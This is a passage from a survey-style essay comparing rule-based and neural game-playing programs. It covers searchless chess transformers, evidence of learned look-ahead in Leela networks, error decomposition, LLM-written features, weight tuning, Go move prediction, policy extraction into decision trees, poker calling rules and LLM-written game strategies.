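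The study doesn't establish how much each reason contributes. The trouble with won games should have been limited, because when the program's five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99 per cent and Stockfish agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice among them. Its play in won positions therefore relied partly on Stockfish's search.

The 2,895 rating led to the label "grandmaster level". In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think this goes beyond the evidence and prefer "master". Online ratings run well above tournament ratings for equally strong players, and nobody has tested these networks at slow tournament time limits. Apart from online blitz, the only reported games against a person are five exhibition games against a player rated 2,100.

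The lower number is more useful for comparing programs. On that scale, Stockfish rated 2,711 when given 50 milliseconds per move, the same time it had when producing the training scores. The network rated about 400 points below Stockfish.

### Better at puzzles, weaker at chess

Newer networks have narrowed the gap. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, May 2026) describes a network trained on games that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, played against itself using search. In a tournament where the rating of Ruoss and colleagues' largest network was fixed at 2,299, the new network reached 2,374 by playing the move it gave the highest probability, and 2,466 by trying every legal move and picking the one with the best predicted result. The two new ratings each have a margin of error of about 36 points. Playing the most probable move takes less than a fiftieth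 of the computation per move that the older network used.

The designers built some chess knowledge into the network, but not the kind that coaches teach. The network can adjust how strongly each square influences every other, so it can link a rook's square to squares a rook's move away. In a small version of the network, this raised the rating by 83 points compared with a standard way of encoding the squares.

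In August 2026, Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the released network further. It had learned to imitate a player that searches, so they trained it on games against itself in which neither side searched. Their best version gained about 17 points, with a margin of 8. In a direct match of 1,000 games, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. They picked this version from many, so the 17 points may slightly overstate the gain.

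They also trained a copy of the network only on puzzle solutions. Its success rate on new puzzles rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, and on the hardest ones from 60 to 68 per cent. No other version improved as much on puzzles, but this one was 258 points weaker in games than the original network. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 169 and lost 730.

Miłosz and colleagues blame the training positions, which did not come from the network's own games. Unlike ordinary positions, puzzles also always contain a winning move, usually a forcing one, so a player trained only on puzzles may learn to expect one in every position. Knowledge of forks, pins and skewers also helps mostly with puzzles, so tactical rules that scored well on puzzles could still lead to poor play in the many positions with nothing to win.

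### What this says about rules

The networks show that a program can play at master level without searching a tree of continuations, so the lack of such a search can't by itself explain why a rule-based player is weak. A weighted sum of coaching features can score the position after each legal move, just as a network can. If the network scores positions much better, either its features are better or it combines them better.

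Stockfish did the calculation in advance, and training compressed 15 billion results into a few hundred million numbers. But coaching advice also condenses past experience. "Castle early" is useful because many players have already learned that a king left in the centre is in danger. The comparison is therefore still a fair test of how much knowledge a player can carry into the game, as long as the network really does no calculating while playing.

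### Look-ahead inside the network

That last condition is doubtful. A transformer processes a position in a series of layers, and it could in principle use them to work out a few moves ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in a 15-layer Leela network, which keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares.

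In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network uses that mate to find the sacrifice, information about h4 should matter before any piece has moved. The researchers tested this by replacing the network's numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position, in which a different move was best. Across their puzzles, the effect was much larger for the square of the player's second move than for other squares, apart from the altered square and the square of the first move. In one middle layer, replacing the numbers for the second move's square cut the odds of the correct first move enough that a probability of 50 per cent would fall to 13 per cent.

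They also found a connection that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. The strength of this connection is one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, and setting it to zero would reduce a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple program to read the square of the player's second move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

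The puzzles were not typical positions. From an initial 900,000, the researchers kept only the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network could not. They don't claim that the network looks ahead in ordinary positions, and they examined only one line of play in each puzzle. A stored pattern for a familiar mate would also involve the mating square, so the experiments don't completely separate calculation from very good pattern recognition.

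Later studies extend the finding. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and processes more than one line of play, though this varies greatly with the position. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke a Leela network's computation into simpler parts and also found signs that it computes several possibilities in parallel.

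The network that Miłosz and colleagues started from solved 99.9 per cent of forced mates in one, 92.6 per cent of mates in three and 58 per cent of mates in five. Whatever the network does internally is therefore less reliable than an ordinary search, which finds short mates with certainty.

A Leela network sometimes finds the right move internally but plays a different one. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles where the last layers replaced a correct sacrifice with a safer move, and found the same signs of look-ahead. To find out why the correct move was overridden, they took terms such as king safety and threats from an old hand-written Stockfish evaluation and measured which ones each layer's preferred moves improved. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while late layers gave more weight to safety.

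The researchers then adjusted the network's internal numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a general set of puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. This is good evidence that a preference for safety caused many of the errors. The adjusted network wouldn't necessarily win more games, both because of what happened to the network trained on puzzles and because caution is sensible in most positions.

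So a searchless network may be doing some of the calculation that a list of rules leaves out, and missing calculation could still explain part of the rules' weakness. Sandmann and colleagues' ratings for each layer hint at how large that part is. They converted the network's state after every layer into a move and had the resulting players compete. With the layers numbered from 0 to 14, the layer 5 player rated 993 and the layer 10 player only 1,082. In one example, the top-ranked moves at these earlier layers were greedy captures and then checks, like those a beginner might choose. The rating rose to 1,356 at layer 12, where Jenner and colleagues had found the connection between later and earlier moves, and to 2,268 at the last layer.

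The 1,082 probably understates the strength of the network's heuristics before look-ahead takes effect, because it comes from forcing a move out of middle layers that were trained to prepare information for later layers. The late layers also do more than pass information between moves, so some of the 1,200 points they add must come from better judgement of the position.

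## Better features or a better model: experiments that change one at a time

When a searchless network plays better than a weighted sum of coaching features, the reason may be its features, its model class, its weights or the amount of training data. Experiments that change one of these at a time can separate their effects, although the results sometimes depend on which one researchers change first.

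### Dividing up the error

Suppose a program estimates White's winning chances from a single feature, the number of white pieces attacking squares next to the black king. The table shows four invented positions and three ways of using the feature, with all chances in percent.

| Position | Attackers | True chance | Average for that number of attackers | Best weighted sum | Weighted sum fitted to A and C only |
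|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 1 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 1 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 2 | 90 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Mean squared error | | | 50 | 150 | 200 |

B and C each have one attacker, so any program that uses only this feature must give them the same estimate. The best estimate is their average, 50, which is off by 10 for each. The four squared errors are 0, 100, 100 and 0, with a mean of 50. This error comes from the feature itself, so no model, weights or amount of data can reduce it.

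A weighted sum does worse because it has to add the same amount for every attacker. The best one starts at 40 and adds 20 per attacker, which gives a mean squared error of 150. The extra 100 comes from the model class, which can't give the second attacker much more weight than the first. Stockfish's programmers dealt with the same problem by squaring king danger.

The last column shows the effect of too little data. A program that has seen only A and C starts at 50 and adds 10 per attacker. It is exactly right about both, but it underestimates D by 20. Its error over all four positions is 200, of which 50 comes from the feature, 100 from the model class and 50 from the shortage of data.

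For any estimate g that uses only the features f, the general rule is

$$\text{mean of }(v-g(f))^2 = \text{mean of }\mathrm{Var}(v\mid f) + \text{mean of }(m(f)-g(f))^2$$

Here v is the true value, Var(v | f) is its variance among positions with the same features, and m(f) is its average among them. The first term on the right is the error due to the features. Statisticians divide the second into approximation error, which remains even with the best weights the model class allows, and estimation error, which comes from fitting the weights to limited data. A more flexible model usually has less approximation error but needs more data. If the program kept a separate estimate for each number of attackers, it could fit the table as well as the feature allows, but it would have no estimate for D if it were fitted only to A and C.

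Now suppose that B is worse than C because White's attacker is pinned. If the programmer adds a yes/no feature for this and refits the weighted sum, the error falls from 150 to about 17, and a more flexible model would remove the rest. If the programmer changes the model first, the error falls from 150 to 50, and the new feature then removes the other 50. The feature therefore reduces the error by about 133 if it is added first but by 50 if it is added second, while the model reduces it by 100 if changed first and about 17 if changed second. The order matters because the pinned attacker had made the effect of a second attacker look more abrupt than it was, so either change could correct part of the same error.

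More seriously, useless features can pass the variance test if there are enough of them. With hundreds of features, hardly any two positions have identical values, so the measured variance is close to zero. Quinlan's 49 features for rook against knight passed meaningfully, because many positions shared the same values and a tree could still classify them all correctly. A list of what stands on each of the 64 squares also passes, but only because it describes nearly the whole position.

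Every coaching feature is computed from the board, so it can't add information to such a list, only make the information easier to use. A flexible model can do some of this work itself. For example, its middle layers can count the attackers. Whether to call that count a feature or part of the model is mostly a matter of definition.

### Features written by language models

Poesia and Sampaio (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, tested how well a simple model could perform with better features. Two small OpenAI language models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, wrote the features as short pieces of Python code, each with a one-line description. Decision trees then combined the features to predict Stockfish's estimate of White's winning chances in positions from Lichess.

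The researchers used two methods to collect features. The first, called F2, starts each round by fitting a random forest to all the features written so far. A random forest averages the predictions of a set of decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the positions. The program scores each feature by how much it contributes to the forest's accuracy. It then shows the language model the most important features and a random selection of the others, with their scores, and asks for ten more. After 100 rounds there are up to 1,000 features. The program rescores all the features every round, because scoring each one by what it added when it arrived would favour the earliest, which had almost no competition.

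The second method, D-ID3, adapts Quinlan's ID3 to add new features as the tree grows. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program finds the end point of the tree that accounts for the most error. It gives the language model the conditions that lead there and a sample of the positions with Stockfish's estimates. In one example, the conditions were that White was less than three points ahead in material, had less than 1.182 times as many pieces as Black and attacked more than about 0.65 times as many squares. The language model suggests features that might explain why the estimates still differ, and the program splits the group using the feature and cut-off that leave the least variance in the two halves. This is close to an automatic version of the variance test, since it looks for features that separate positions the tree treats alike.

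For each method, the researchers kept only the features and fitted a new forest of 500 trees to 200,000 positions. The program looked only one ply ahead to choose a move. The table compares its choices with those of full-strength Stockfish. The errors are root mean square errors in winning chances, in percentage points.

| Model and inputs | Training positions | Error | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
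| Random policy | 0 | | 11.4% |
| Forest, raw board | 200,000 | 24.8 | 14.5% |
| Forest, F2 features by GPT-4o mini | 200,000 | 16.3 | 16.7% |
| Forest, D-ID3 features by GPT-4o mini | 200,000 | 15.6 | 17.2% |
| Forest, F2 features by GPT-5 mini | 200,000 | 16.9 | 31.4% |
| Forest, D-ID3 features by GPT-5 mini | 200,000 | 16.0 | 33.5% |
| Network, raw board | 50 million | 16.1 | 30.3% |
| Network, raw board | 500 million | | 58.5% |

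All five forests used the same kind of model and the same number of positions, so comparing them shows the effect of the features. In every case, the code features reduced the mean squared error by more than half. The raw-board forest's inputs described almost the whole position, so missing information can't explain why it did so badly. But each split in its trees tested a single square, and a tree can easily miss a queen on a square it never tests. One function that adds up the material replaces tests of all 64 squares.

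The forests barely improved when trained on more than 200,000 positions, which suggests that their remaining error came mainly from the features or the trees. The network, which had the same design as Ruoss and colleagues' largest one, needed 50 million positions to do about as well as the best forest. With 1,000 test positions, the difference between 33.5 and 30.3 per cent could easily be due to chance. The 58.5 per cent comes from Ruoss and colleagues' own experiment, which used ten times as much data, so the two network results may not be strictly comparable, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. A network that starts from the raw board has to learn to count material from examples, while the language models had already been trained on text about chess.

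The random policy matched Stockfish's move 11.4 per cent of the time, which is surprisingly high. With about 30 legal moves, a random choice should match only about 3 per cent of the time, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If many test positions had only a few legal moves, every method got some easy matches. Moves chosen using GPT-4o mini's features matched Stockfish's only about 6 percentage points more often than random moves did.

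### Accurate scores, wrong moves

GPT-4o mini's features predicted winning chances slightly better than GPT-5 mini's but matched Stockfish's move only about half as often. This is possible because choosing a move means comparing positions that differ by only one move. Suppose three moves lead to true winning chances of 70, 65 and 55 per cent. A program that scores them 50, 45 and 35 is wrong by 20 points on each move but still plays the best one. A program that scores them 66, 67 and 58 is wrong by at most 4 points but plays the second-best move.

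Poesia and Sampaio don't say why the two sets of features differed so much. GPT-4o mini's features may have been too coarse. The examples in the paper count material, pieces and attacked squares, and most quiet moves don't change the material or the number of pieces. A better variance test for choosing moves would compare positions reachable in one move from the same position. To do well, features would then have to distinguish between the available moves, not just identify which side is ahead.

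The descriptions of the features can also be misleading. GPT-5 mini described one as "King safety pressure", a weighted sum of attackers near each king, but the code counts only pieces that attack the king's own square, so the feature is zero unless a king is in check. Its importance was 0.005, the lowest of the ten features listed. Someone who read only the description might conclude that king safety hardly matters, when the fault was in the code. Two of GPT-4o mini's printed features have different descriptions but calculate the same material balance.

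Anyone who can read Python can find such mistakes in a single feature, but the whole player is harder to understand because one chess model can contain up to 50,000 lines of code. Its trees can be 50 questions deep, so scoring one position with 500 trees can take up to 25,000 comparisons, and the program repeats this for every legal move. The model meets Lipton's least demanding standard, that each part makes sense, but a person could not realistically follow one of its decisions by hand. The researchers didn't have it play any games, so it has no rating.

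### Learning weights for existing features

KnightCap, a chess program from the late 1990s, is a cleaner test of weights. In *KnightCap*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver had the program play on a free chess server and adjust the weights of its hand-made features after each game. It started with a rating of about 1,650 and all weights at zero except the piece values. After 308 games in three days, its rating had reached 2,150.

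The method compares the program's evaluations during a game. If the evaluation falls from one move to the next, the earlier one was probably too high. The program corrects its weights with

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\sum_t \nabla J_t\,(d_t+\lambda d_{t+1}+\lambda^2 d_{t+2}+\dots)$$

J is the evaluation at the end of the program's predicted line of play, d is the change in J by the next move, and α sets the size of the correction. The gradient ∇J measures how much each weight affected the evaluation. The researchers set λ to 0.7, so later changes count for less. If the evaluation falls by 1 and then by 0.5, the correction for the first position is based on −1 − 0.35 = −1.35, and the program lowers the weights of the features that had counted in its favour. The program ignored rises in the evaluation unless it had predicted the opponent's move, because otherwise it might have learned to expect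 blunders.

The 500-point gain overstates the value of good weights. A feature with a weight of zero has no effect, so the experiment effectively added the features and tuned their weights at the same time. Baxter and colleagues compared the learned weights with a set chosen by hand, and found the learned ones perhaps 50 to 100 points better. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 50 points, so this smaller gain is uncertain. Most of the 500-point gain probably came from having the features with roughly sensible weights.

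Good features can still look useless if their weights are bad. When every weight started at the value of a pawn, the program's rating began at about 1,250 and reached only 1,550 after more than 1,000 games. In another trial, the program started with the usual piece values but learned from 600 games against itself. This version scored 11 per cent against the one that had learned online, a rating difference of about 350 points. Both versions used the same features and model class.

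The researchers suggested that KnightCap's games against itself were too similar and too unlike normal play. *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search* (2009), by Joel Veness and colleagues, describes Meep, a program that overcame this problem with the same kind of model, a weighted sum of hand-made features. Meep started with small random weights, learned only from games against itself and reached master level against people online. It had much more to learn from in each game because it also learned from many positions inside each search, while KnightCap learned from only one position per move.

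Many engine programmers use a simpler method that Peter Österlund, who wrote the engine Texel, described in 2014. It starts with a large collection of positions from finished games and adjusts the weights to minimise

$$E=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left(r_i-\frac{1}{1+10^{-Ks_i/400}}\right)^2$$

For position i, r is the result of the game (1, ½ or 0), s is the engine's score after playing out the captures, and K is a constant that converts scores into expected results. The tuner changes one weight slightly, keeps the change if E falls, and repeats until no small change lowers E. Other programmers have tuned weights to match a stronger engine's scores instead. David and colleagues had previously tuned weights with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and randomly alter the best sets of weights. Their program started from random weights and reached grandmaster level, but the programmers had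 already supplied all the features. No tuning method could have separated positions B and C in the invented example.

### Giving hand-made features to a neural network

*Giraffe* (Lai, 2015) replaced a weighted sum with a neural network and also changed the hand-designed inputs. Its 363 inputs included the coordinates of each piece, how far bishops, rooks and queens could move in each direction, and the least valuable attacker and defender of every square. These inputs describe the position in terms a player would recognise, but none is a judgement like "doubled pawns are weak".

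With a basic weighted sum, Lai's engine played slightly below the level of a Candidate Master, a title that usually requires a rating of 2,200. The final version played at about the level of an International Master, or 2,400. But Lai had also changed the search, and in separate tests the two main changes added about 26 and 20 points, each with a margin of 12. They account for perhaps a quarter of the improvement. The rest came from the inputs, the network and its training, whose effects the comparison can't separate.

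Lai trained networks on 5 million positions to imitate Stockfish's evaluation and looked for input features that made this easier. Adding the distances that knights, kings and pawns could move made no difference, and he concluded that the network could learn by itself how they moved. A feature that a weighted sum needs may therefore be redundant in a network.

Even when two sets of inputs contain the same information, one can be much easier to learn from. If the inputs are yes/no facts about each square, moving a bishop one square changes them just as much as moving it across the board. If the inputs are the bishop's coordinates, a one-square move changes them only slightly, while a move across the board changes them a lot. Lai expected coordinates to help a network apply what it learned about one square to nearby squares. The variance test can't distinguish the two encodings, because both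 give the bishop's position.

To measure what the network had learned about strategy, Lai used 1,500 positions on themes such as open files and control of the centre. At first the network evaluated positions only by the values of the pieces, and the engine scored about 6,000 points out of 15,000. After learning from games against itself, it scored about 9,500. To avoid KnightCap's problem with repetitive games, Lai had started from millions of different positions and played one random move in each.

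A network may also be weak because of poor weights rather than too simple a design. DeepChess, the network that David and colleagues trained to compare positions, was right 98.0 per cent of the time, while a smaller network trained on the same task was right 95.4 per cent. But when they trained a network of the smaller size to imitate DeepChess, it reached 97.1 per cent. So at least 1.7 points of the small network's 2.6-point deficit came from its training rather than its size.

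### Patterns and networks in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board. Each tries to control more of the board than the other, and they capture stones by surrounding them. Strong players recognise many good moves from the shape of the nearby stones, so researchers have long tried to predict expert moves from these shapes. They measure how often a program's first choice is the move the expert played. No program could reach 100 per cent, because experts sometimes choose different moves in the same position.

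*Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (Coulom, 2007) describes each move as a team of features. Each feature has a strength, and the program multiplies these to get the move's strength. The probability of a move is its strength divided by the total strength of all legal moves. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the model is a weighted sum in another form.

The strengths are easy to read. Extending a group of stones that the opponent has just threatened to capture has a strength of 11.37, while putting one's own stones in immediate danger of capture has a strength of 0.06. In one example, the extension is also two lines from the edge (1.49), close to the last two moves (2.84 and 3.08) and in a disputed area (1.41). Multiplying these five strengths gives the move a total strength of about 209.

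After training on only 652 games, the program predicted 34.9 per cent of moves in other games. But Coulom called it a "terribly weak" player without search, because it mixed good-looking moves with huge blunders. Adding the same knowledge to a program that searched raised that program's winning rate against the engine GNU Go from 38 to 91 per cent on a small 9-by-9 board.

Wistuba, Schaefers and Platzner (2012) compared four ways of setting the features' strengths in *Comparison of Bayesian Move Prediction Systems for Computer Go*, using the same features and the same 10,000 games. Coulom's method predicted 37.9 per cent of moves, and the two other advanced methods predicted 37.4 and 35.3 per cent. The simplest method set each feature's strength to the share of times that experts chose a move with that feature when one was available. It predicted only 30.2 per cent, partly because it ignored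 the other moves available, so a good pattern scored low if it often appeared when another move was more urgent. Doubling the number of games improved each method by only about one percentage point, so choosing a good method mattered more than collecting more games.

Xiao and Müller (2016), in *Factorization Ranking Model for Move Prediction in the Game of Go*, changed both the features and the model, which makes the effect of the order visible. Their two models gave bonuses to pairs of features as well as to single ones. The largest pattern set had 152,872 shapes and therefore almost 12 billion possible pairs, far too many for separate weights. Each feature instead had a list of five or ten numbers, and the program calculated the bonus for a pair from the two lists. The older model learned to label each move as the expert's choice or not. The new one learned to compare all the legal moves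 in a position. With 20,000 training games and lists of ten numbers, they predicted these shares of expert moves:

| Patterns | Older model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 only | 31.94% | 34.01% |
| With large patterns | 37.69% | 38.75% |

Changing the model first adds 2.07 points, and the large patterns then add 4.74. In the reverse order, the patterns add 5.75 and the model adds 1.06. The features matter more in either order, but the model adds about twice as much when it is changed first. The large patterns also needed more data. Going from 1,000 to 20,000 games improved the new model by 2.8 points with large patterns and by 1.2 without them.

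These two models were similar. Changing the model had a much larger effect in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that was the first to beat a professional on a full-size board, whose two models differed much more. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, report that AlphaGo's main network predicted 57.0 per cent of expert moves, while its fast policy, a weighted sum of small pattern features, predicted 24.2 per cent. The 33-point difference exaggerates the advantage of networks, because the designers had restricted the fast policy to features it could compute quickly. The fast policy took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the network.

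A fairer comparison is with the best pattern models, which predicted about 38 per cent of moves in games from the same Go server. When Silver and colleagues gave their network only the stones on the board and the previous moves, it predicted 55.7 per cent. The network trained on about seven times as many positions as the largest set in Wistuba and colleagues' comparison. At a gain of one percentage point per doubling of the training data, that much data would have closed only about 3 points of the 18-point gap for the pattern models. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the network's ability to build and combine its own features.

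Hand-made features added only 1.3 points to AlphaGo's network, while large patterns had added 5.75 to Xiao and Müller's older model. The experiments used different features, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with Lai's finding that a network can learn some of what a designer would otherwise supply as features. If a concept adds little to a strong network, that is therefore only weak evidence that the concept is unimportant, because the network may already have learned something equivalent from the raw board.

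Silver and colleagues also changed only the weights, keeping the network's design and inputs the same. They copied the network that imitated experts and trained the copy to win games against earlier versions of itself. The copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original, which corresponds to a lead of at least 240 Elo points. Without any search, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 games before each move.

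## Turning a strong player into rules, programs and words

A strong program such as AlphaGo can supply a move for as many positions as anyone wants to try, which gives it an advantage over a coach as a source of rules. Researchers have used strong programs this way to train decision trees and to find short rules for poker. More recently, they have had language models write strategies as code or prose.

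### Copying a player into a decision tree

The simplest way to copy an engine is to record its games and train a decision tree to pick the same moves. But the tree's errors can compound when it plays its own games. Suppose it departs from the engine's choice in 2 per cent of positions from the engine's games. At that rate, it will depart at least once in 55 per cent of 40-move games. It may then reach a kind of position the engine never gets into, such as one where it has left its queen undefended, and it has no training examples for that. If every move after the first error were also wrong, the tree would make about 13 errors in an average game, compared with 0.8 at a constant 2 per cent.

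An algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, avoids this problem by collecting positions from the student's own games. Osbert Bastani and colleagues adapted it to decision trees in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). Their method, VIPER, repeats five steps:

1. Play some games with the latest tree. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the strong player plays instead.
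2. Look up the strong player's move in every position that came up.
3. Add these positions and moves to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training sample in which positions appear more often if a mistake there would be costly.
5. Train a new tree on the sample.

After a fixed number of rounds, the program keeps the tree that did best in testing.

Step 4 is the main addition to DAgger, which treats all positions alike. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to games with several learning players, gives the weight of a position s as

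$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

V(s) is the strong player's average result from position s, and Q(s, a) is its average result if it first makes move a. Suppose the best move in a quiet position gives a 70 per cent chance of winning and the worst gives 65 per cent. The weight is the difference, 5. If the worst move instead gives 10 per cent, the weight is 60, and the position is twelve times as likely to enter the sample. This weighting helps the tree avoid rare but disastrous errors.

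The formula suits games with few possible actions. In chess, nearly every position has some legal move that gives away a queen or rook, so nearly all would get a high weight. A chess version would probably need to weight positions by the mistakes a tree is likely to make, rather than by the worst legal move.

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on Pong, a simplified version of Pong, and balancing a pole on a moving cart. In the cart task, a position consists of four numbers and the only choice is whether to push left or right. In all three tasks, the tree did as well as the neural network it copied. They also proved that the tree for simplified Pong never loses, which would be much harder to prove for a network. *MoËT* (2019), a follow-up that combines several trees, used Pong, the cart and three other small control tasks.

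*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but, even on problems of this size, don't offer the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

Other researchers have extracted short programs instead of trees. In 2018 Abhinav Verma and colleagues used a trained network to guide a search for programs that steer a car in a racing simulator. The programs drove more smoothly than the networks and worked better on unfamiliar tracks. But in 2025 Levi Lelis and colleagues re-examined four studies that had reported this kind of advantage. They found that networks could work just as well in new conditions after simple changes to their training, such as giving them the same limited inputs as the programs or rewarding more cautious driving. The original comparisons had changed other things besides the type of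 model.

VIPER solves the problem of choosing which positions to learn from, but Poesia and Sampaio's results with the raw board suggest that a decision tree for chess would also need good features.

### Short rules from solved poker games

Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so a good strategy has to include some bluffs. For two-player poker, programs can compute an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average. These strategies can be very large, and the one for a form of two-player Texas hold 'em took up 6 terabytes.

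In *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies*, Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016) looked for rules in a game small enough to solve many times. Each player puts in 50 cents and gets a card numbered from 1 to 10. The first player bets up to $3 in steps of 10 cents, and the second calls or folds. If all cards are equally likely, the first player should bet $1.80 with a 10 and nothing with a card from 3 to 6. With a 1, the worst card, the first player should also bet $1.80 about 64 per cent of the time, so that the opponent can't tell the bluff from the 10.

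The solution changes with the odds of holding each card. Ganzfried and Yusuf solved 100,000 versions of the game with different odds and trained decision trees on 64,000 of them. Deeper trees predicted the solutions better, but their size grew exponentially with depth. According to *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021), this line of work produced rules for when to make a very large or very small bet and when to call one.

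Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, derived the rule for calling. They started from a principle that many strong players already use. Suppose a player bluffs with a hopeless hand by betting b into a pot of P, and the opponent calls with probability α. The bluffer wins P if the opponent folds and loses b if the opponent calls, so the average profit is

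$$(1-\alpha)P - \alpha b$$

A bluff breaks even when the opponent calls with frequency α = P/(P + b), where P is the pot and b is the bet. Players know this as the minimum defence frequency. It is one half for a pot-sized bet and two thirds for a half-pot bet. If the opponent calls less often, bluffing with every weak hand makes a profit.

But it would be a mistake to call half the time against someone who almost always has the better hand. Ganzfried and Chiswick therefore added the bettor's range advantage, R, which is the probability that the bettor's card is higher plus half the probability of a tie. They solved 100,000 random games for each of three bet sizes and looked for a formula that predicted how often to call. The simplest good one was

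$$\text{calling frequency} = \min\left(\alpha,\ \alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}R + \tfrac{1}{4}\right)$$

Stated in words, the rule is that the player calls at the minimum defence frequency unless the bettor's range advantage, R, is above one half, in which case the player lowers that frequency by half of R's excess over one half. Against a half-pot bet with R = 0.7, the player calls 57 per cent of the time instead of 67. A further refinement sets the calling frequency to 1 − R when R is above 0.75.

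| Rule | Typical error in calling frequency (root mean square, percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Minimum defence frequency alone | 9.3 |
| With range advantage | 5.7 |
| With the refinement above 0.75 | 4.9 |
| Best quadratic formula, six coefficients | 3.8 |

So a rule a player can remember comes within about one percentage point of a formula that few people could use at the table. Rounding the coefficients of the basic rule to easy numbers made it only about half a point worse. But the refinement is crude in places. For a half-pot bet, the recommended frequency falls abruptly from 54 to 25 per cent as R passes 0.75.

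How much money these errors lose depends on the opponent. Suppose a player should call a pot-sized bet 50 per cent of the time but calls only 45. An opponent who notices can make an average profit of a tenth of the pot on every hopeless bluff, while one who doesn't notice may gain nothing. Ganzfried and Chiswick didn't measure these losses or have anyone play by the rule. Their game also has no raises, and the formula uses the exact odds of every card, which a real player would have to estimate. The result is good evidence that a short rule can summarise much of one decision in a solved game, but weaker evidence that the rule would win money in full poker.

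### Strategies written as code

Language models can write rules as ordinary computer programs and revise them after a lost game. Anyone can read the code, but a program's wins may come from the rules in it or from a search that uses them.

*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested rules that play without search. The game is a simplified sumo match between two balls with limited energy, in which a ball loses if it touches the edge of the ring. One language model writes a strategy, and another reviews records of the strategy's matches and suggests corrections. Once a strategy wins more than 60 per cent of its matches against earlier successful ones, it joins them as an opponent for future versions.

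The first strategy put avoiding the edge above everything else. Otherwise it moved towards the opponent, explored if it couldn't see one, and rested when its energy was low. These are rules a coach could give in words. After 20 rounds of improvement, the program won every match against a random player and against three programs that language models had written with simpler methods. Its rules alone produced these wins. But the opponents were weak, and the most basic of the three programs had won only 54 per cent of its matches against the random player. The study didn't compare the program with a trained network or a human-written strategy.

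*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) uses code to represent the rules of a game instead of advice on how to play it. For each of ten games, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received a description and five sample games played at random. It wrote a program that lists the legal moves and works out their effects, then corrected the program whenever its results didn't match the samples. A Monte Carlo tree search used this program to run 1,000 simulations before each move.

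The search player beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves, in nine of the ten games. A player forfeited if it tried an illegal move or its program crashed. The clearest result was in Connect Four, where the search player won all 200 games, only three of them by forfeit. Other results mainly reflect Gemini's trouble with the rules. It forfeited all 200 games of backgammon and 189 of the 200 games it lost in an unfamiliar chess variant.

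Lehrach and colleagues also had Gemini write evaluation functions and chose the best ones in a tournament. These improved play in only two of the ten games, a larger version of tic-tac-toe and a bargaining game. In the other eight, the search did just as well when it finished each simulation with random moves instead, so nearly all of the player's strength came from search.

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had a language model write both the heuristics and the search. Every game used the same search, but each had its own heuristics for choosing which moves to try first and judging how good a position was. Card games also had heuristics for guessing the hidden cards. The researchers tested new heuristics with a fixed search and compared new searches using the same heuristics, so that good heuristics could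 not hide a weak search, or the reverse.

They then played the combined programs against specialised engines in ten classic games. At medium and high settings, the engines won nearly every game. Against the easiest settings, the combined programs scored 32 to 41 per cent in Othello, at most 10 per cent in Go on a 9-by-9 board and at most 7 per cent in chess. The researchers concluded that search makes better use of the available heuristics but can't make up for missing knowledge. But when paired with the same search, the written heuristics beat small neural networks in nearly every game, and they were also stronger without any search.

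Stockfish 11 also relied on written features, so the poor chess result doesn't mean that written knowledge is too weak for chess. Stockfish's features had been tuned for years, and its search was designed specifically for chess.

A single program can also mix rules and search. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, started with four handwritten strategies for a capture-the-flag game with three boats on each side. The neural networks they had previously trained for the game had failed to beat their handwritten strategies. Over 400 rounds, a language model rewrote the strategies, and each new champion joined the opponents that later versions faced.

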